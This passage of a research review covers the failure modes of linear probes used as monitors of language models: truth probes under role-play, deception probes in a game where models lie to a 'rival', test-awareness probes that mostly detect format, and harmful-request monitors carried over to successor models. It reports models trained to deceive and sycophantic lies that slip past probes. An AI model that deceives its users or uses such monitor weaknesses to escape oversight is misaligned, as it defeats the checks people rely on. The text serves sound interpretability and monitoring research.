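The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers used a different direction, taken from the token before the answer, that separates questions answered "Yes" from those answered "No". Without a conversation, adding this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma say "No" more often to questions about chakras. The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation, so steering that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

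### Role-play

A model asked to play Darwin will say that light travels through the aether. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes to test whether the model also represents such claims as true. They had fitted the probes on plain statements, so they first had to check that the probes also worked in a chat, where the model receives text inside a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

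On held-out true and false statements placed inside the template, the plain-text probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. A probe fitted within the template would reach about 0.98. The template mainly added a constant to the scores, so comparisons between groups of statements were still valid. But at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, the plain-text probe fell to chance, which weakens some of the study's own evidence because several of its supporting analyses use layer 30. Testing the probe on held-out statements inside the template needs no new labels, and without this check a researcher could easily have mistaken a broken probe for a model without beliefs.

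The main comparison is between false statements Darwin would have accepted, such as the claim about the aether, and false statements he would have rejected. A probe that tracked only truth would score both low, while one affected by Darwin's opinions would score the ones he accepted higher. The researchers made this comparison for 15 historical characters and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1.

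Prompting and ordinary fine-tuning produced convincing characters but hardly changed the probe scores. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers, false claims the character would accept scored 0.43 in Llama, only 0.05 more than before. True statements the character would also accept scored 0.86. When a user challenged the character's false beliefs, the fine-tuned model defended them only 14% of the time.

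Open Character Training, a more intensive method than ordinary fine-tuning, had a larger effect. It first trains the model to match a written description of a character, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. At layer 56, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.20 more than scores for other false claims, whereas the difference after ordinary fine-tuning was close to zero. The model also defended these beliefs 62% of the time.

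The largest shift came from emergent misalignment rather than from playing a historical character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model behave badly in general. After Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, the probe's scores for statements denying historical atrocities rose by 0.29, while its scores for plain factual errors rose by only 0.01. However, models trained this way also defended false claims on subjects where the scores had barely changed, so defending a claim is weak evidence that they believe it.

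These findings seem to conflict with those from the chakras conversation, where playing a role was enough to reverse a truth probe. A likely reason is that the conversations had the model repeatedly commit to a view on the exact topic of the test questions, while a prompt to play Darwin contains nothing about the aether. The position of the statement probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results whether they put statements in the user's turn or the model's. The studies also used different models, so running both designs on one model would show which difference matters.

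### Fitting only on truthful answers

Researchers often fit a truth probe on cases where the model answers truthfully, then apply it where the model may be lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of fitting data can push the AUROC on the second set of cases far below 0.5, so a score that low is not enough to conclude that the model has learned to hide the truth.

The experiment is a small game. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and a user then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

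| Who asks | Secret bit (the true answer) | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the two ally rows, the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe fitted only on allies is the same whichever answer is used as the label. As with Alice's prompts in the quirky models, the fitting data can't show which answer the probe will track. Only the rival trials can show this, because a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will rank the true answers backwards there.

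With rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true answer and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to one. Suppose two rival trials with a secret bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a secret bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. The trial with a 1 scores higher in one of the four possible pairs of a 1 and a 0, so the AUROC for the true answer is 0.25. For the prescribed answer the labels are swapped, so the other three pairs are now in the correct order and the AUROC is 0.75. In the same way, an AUROC of 0.006 for the true answer means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, and we can't tell from either number alone whether the model still represents the true answer.

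Jayabahu trained several models on the game with rewards and simply instructed others to play it. For the main results, the prompt also assigned a random letter to each answer, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write. These are AUROCs for the secret bit on rival trials at the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
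|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with smaller updates | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with rewards | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row averages three training runs. In every row, a probe fitted on both allies and rivals recovered the secret bit perfectly, so the activations still encoded it. The last two models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false. Their ally probes did not reverse. When both interpretations give identical labels, the one a probe fits therefore depends on the model and its training.

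Jayabahu points out that this is another form of the polarity problem. Bürger and colleagues' formula applies if *p* is 1 for an ally and −1 for a rival. A probe fitted only on allies then follows *g* + *r*, and adding rivals lets us isolate *g*, just as adding negated statements did. In the models whose ally probes reversed at the end of the network, probes at earlier layers ranked the rival trials perfectly. Mallen and colleagues found something similar in their quirky models, so an earlier layer may be the best choice when no labelled lies are available.

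The comparison has two important weaknesses. Fitting on both groups used about 700 examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers. Fitting on both groups also required labelled lies, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

The other weakness is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a follow-up, the model had to work out the bit. For example, the prompt said that queue P held 74 items and queue Q held 21, and that the bit was 1 if P held fewer. In Gemma, a probe fitted on both groups was at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned from rewards to play this version properly, so the most striking results apply only to a bit that the prompt states.

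A perfect AUROC also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. Steering the first Gemma model along the direction fitted on both groups made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The model keeps the information, but this experiment gives no evidence that its answers depend on that direction.

### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare a model under several prompts, a researcher can fit a new probe for each prompt or use one frozen probe throughout. Jayabahu did both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals. Jayabahu fitted every probe on ally trials, and the model's weights never changed.

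Probes refitted for each wording had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, fitted under one wording and applied to the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on new ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The refitted result alone would suggest that the change in wording had made the model hide the truth. The model's behaviour also didn't show which refitted probes would fail. Two wordings led it to deceive rivals about 80% of the time, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 for one and 0.080 for the other.

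But freezing a probe can also mislead in the opposite way, by making it look as if a model has lost information that it merely encodes differently. When Jayabahu took a direction fitted on both groups with a stated bit and applied it to the game with an inferred bit, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in Gemma. Probes refitted on the new game reached 1.000 by layer 24.

Any change in a frozen probe's scores must come from the activations, but the probe can't detect truth along a direction it doesn't use. A refitted probe can find a new direction, but it may instead find another feature that fits the labels. If both probes agree, the result is much safer. If only the refitted probe works, the model probably now represents truth along a different direction, provided that the fitting data distinguish truth from the obvious alternatives.

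Whether the probe is refitted can matter a lot for models trained to play characters. After Open Character Training, Llama's refitted probe had a cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original one, against 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning. Both probes detected the rise in the character's false beliefs, but only the refitted one detected a fall in belief in modern truths that people in the character's era would have rejected, such as germ theory in the early nineteenth century. Sturgeon and colleagues had behavioural evidence for this fall, since the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. Without that evidence, choosing between the probes would have been hard.

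### Dependence on the fitting prompt

The wording used to fit a probe can matter more than the model it is fitted on. According to Jayabahu, Natarajan and colleagues tested about 2,000 deception probes on the same data and found that the choice of instructions used to fit them explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this using probes that detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually build these probes by taking the difference between the mean activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that describe ordinary use. There are many ways to announce a test, and each study uses one. Noël wrote six announcements and six descriptions of ordinary use, then tried all 36 pairings with the same task text.

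Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, while directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. The probes from different wordings also gave different scores, which a low ordinary cosine alone would not prove. Two earlier studies of whether larger models are better at recognising tests found opposite trends. On four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Both published correlations lie within that range. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

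Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. A much larger share came from the interaction between model and wording, so different wordings rank the models in different orders. Averaging over more wordings, rather than testing on more questions, can fix that. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need about nine wordings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. The measured differences between the Qwen2.5 models were so small that, with the same test questions, no number of wordings would have been enough.

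The test data are also a problem, because a classifier that counted words could tell the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël rebuilt one study's directions with shuffled labels, so that the directions carried no information about testing, and they still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. This fits Devbunova's finding that such probes mostly detect format.

The exact percentages come from four models and a deliberately varied set of wordings, so they shouldn't be applied to other probes. The correlations also ranged from negative to positive in two other model families. Truth probes may be less vulnerable, because the contrast is in the statement rather than in an announcement around it. Deception probes that rely on an instruction to lie have the same weakness as the ones Noël tested.

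### Carrying a probe over to a successor

Developers regularly replace their models, and refitting a probe each time takes considerable work. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe fitted to an old model can be reused on a new one. The probe was meant to detect whether a request is harmful. It was fitted on data from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

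Each probe was fitted on a base model and applied unchanged to two successors. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model, which had been trained to imitate the written reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives AUROCs on types of request that were absent from the fitting data:

| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | New probe on distilled model | Base probe on chat model | New probe on chat model |
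|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes performed almost as well on the successor models as on the originals, and a new probe was at most about 0.03 better. On a second collection of prompts, applying an old probe to a successor changed the AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.053. Yet the difference between the mean activations for safe and unsafe requests had rotated by 31° to 35° in the distilled models and by 17° to 34° in the chat models.

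Simple geometry predicts only a small loss from a rotation of that size. If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is 87% for 30°. By the formula that links separation to AUROC, a probe that would have had an AUROC of 0.90 without the rotation falls to about 0.87.

The probes on distilled models did slightly better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation a new probe could achieve. One likely reason is that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's direction, where it can't affect the score. Directions built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the angle is a poor warning sign that a probe has degraded.

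Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a more general account of what can survive a change of model. They prove that if two models have final layers of the same width and give identical output scores, their final activations satisfy *h*′ = *Ah* + *c* for some invertible matrix *A* and constant vector *c*, under certain technical conditions. Every linear probe on the first model then has a counterpart on the second that gives the same scores. If the original probe's direction is *w*, the counterpart's is (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, which may be very different. For example, if *A* swaps two coordinates, a probe that used the first coordinate in the original model must use the second in the other model.

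So the theorem implies that the information remains available to a linear probe, and that someone who can estimate *A* can translate the old probe without new labels. It doesn't guarantee that a frozen probe will work. Lee and Kondor report using a related method to transfer safety monitors from a Qwen model to a Mistral model. Real successor models don't give identical outputs, so the proof doesn't cover them, and success with them is an empirical result.

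The results for successor models are encouraging but cover an easy case, because nothing in these models' training rewarded them for hiding whether a request is harmful. Tsatsos also ran the chat models without their chat template, and at some layers of Llama a template alone reduced a truth probe to chance. Cooney's models suggest that training a model to give false answers may impair probes more. Even ordinary post-training made sycophantic lies harder for truth probes to detect.

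### Recalibrating the threshold

A monitor also needs a threshold, and a shift in all the scores can make that threshold unsuitable without changing the AUROC. This may have happened with the distilled models. At a threshold of zero, the probes on base models flagged 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful but aren't. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC had hardly changed.

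New material caused a bigger problem, even with the model unchanged. Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, then applied it to toxic requests from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The toxic requests scored lower, so the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of them.

Recalibration means scoring labelled examples from the new setting and moving the threshold. Harmless examples are usually easy to collect, and they are enough to control false alarms. With 200 of them and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Harmful examples are still needed to measure how many real cases the monitor will catch.

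Changing the threshold cannot fix a probe that ranks examples poorly, though. On OR-Bench, the base probes had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier given only the text. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.70 that catches 90% of harmful requests will also flag about 70% of harmless ones. With truth probes, a threshold is sometimes unnecessary because one can compare the scores for the "Yes" and "No" versions of the same question.

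### Diagnosing a failure

Most of these failures have more than one possible cause, and a further comparison can usually narrow them down.

| Observed failure | Possible causes | Comparison that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC falls to about 0.5 in a new context | The layer no longer contains the information, or encodes it along another direction | Fit a new probe on labelled examples from the new context. If it works on held-out examples, the information is still there |
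| AUROC falls far below 0.5 when the model lies | The probe tracks the prescribed answer, or the model no longer represents the truth | Fit on truthful and deceptive cases together, then test on new deceptive cases |
| The ranking reverses only on the topic of a conversation | The model is playing a role, or its belief has changed | Change the role or challenge the claim, then score the same questions again |
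| Refitted probes disagree between prompts or checkpoints | The activations changed, or fitting picked out a different feature | Apply one frozen probe to all of them and report both sets of results |
| False claims score higher after fine-tuning | The model believes them, all its scores have shifted, or the direction has rotated | Score unrelated true and false claims with both the frozen and a refitted probe, and challenge the model on the claims |
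| One model scores higher than another | The models differ, or the wording used for fitting favours one of them | Repeat the fitting with many wordings and see whether the order stays the same |
| AUROC holds but false alarms increase | All the scores have shifted, or the new harmless examples are harder | Score the same harmless examples in the old and new settings |
| The probe works on one dataset and is weak on another | It relies on particular words, or the new cases are harder for any probe | Compare it with a text-only classifier and with a probe fitted on the new dataset |
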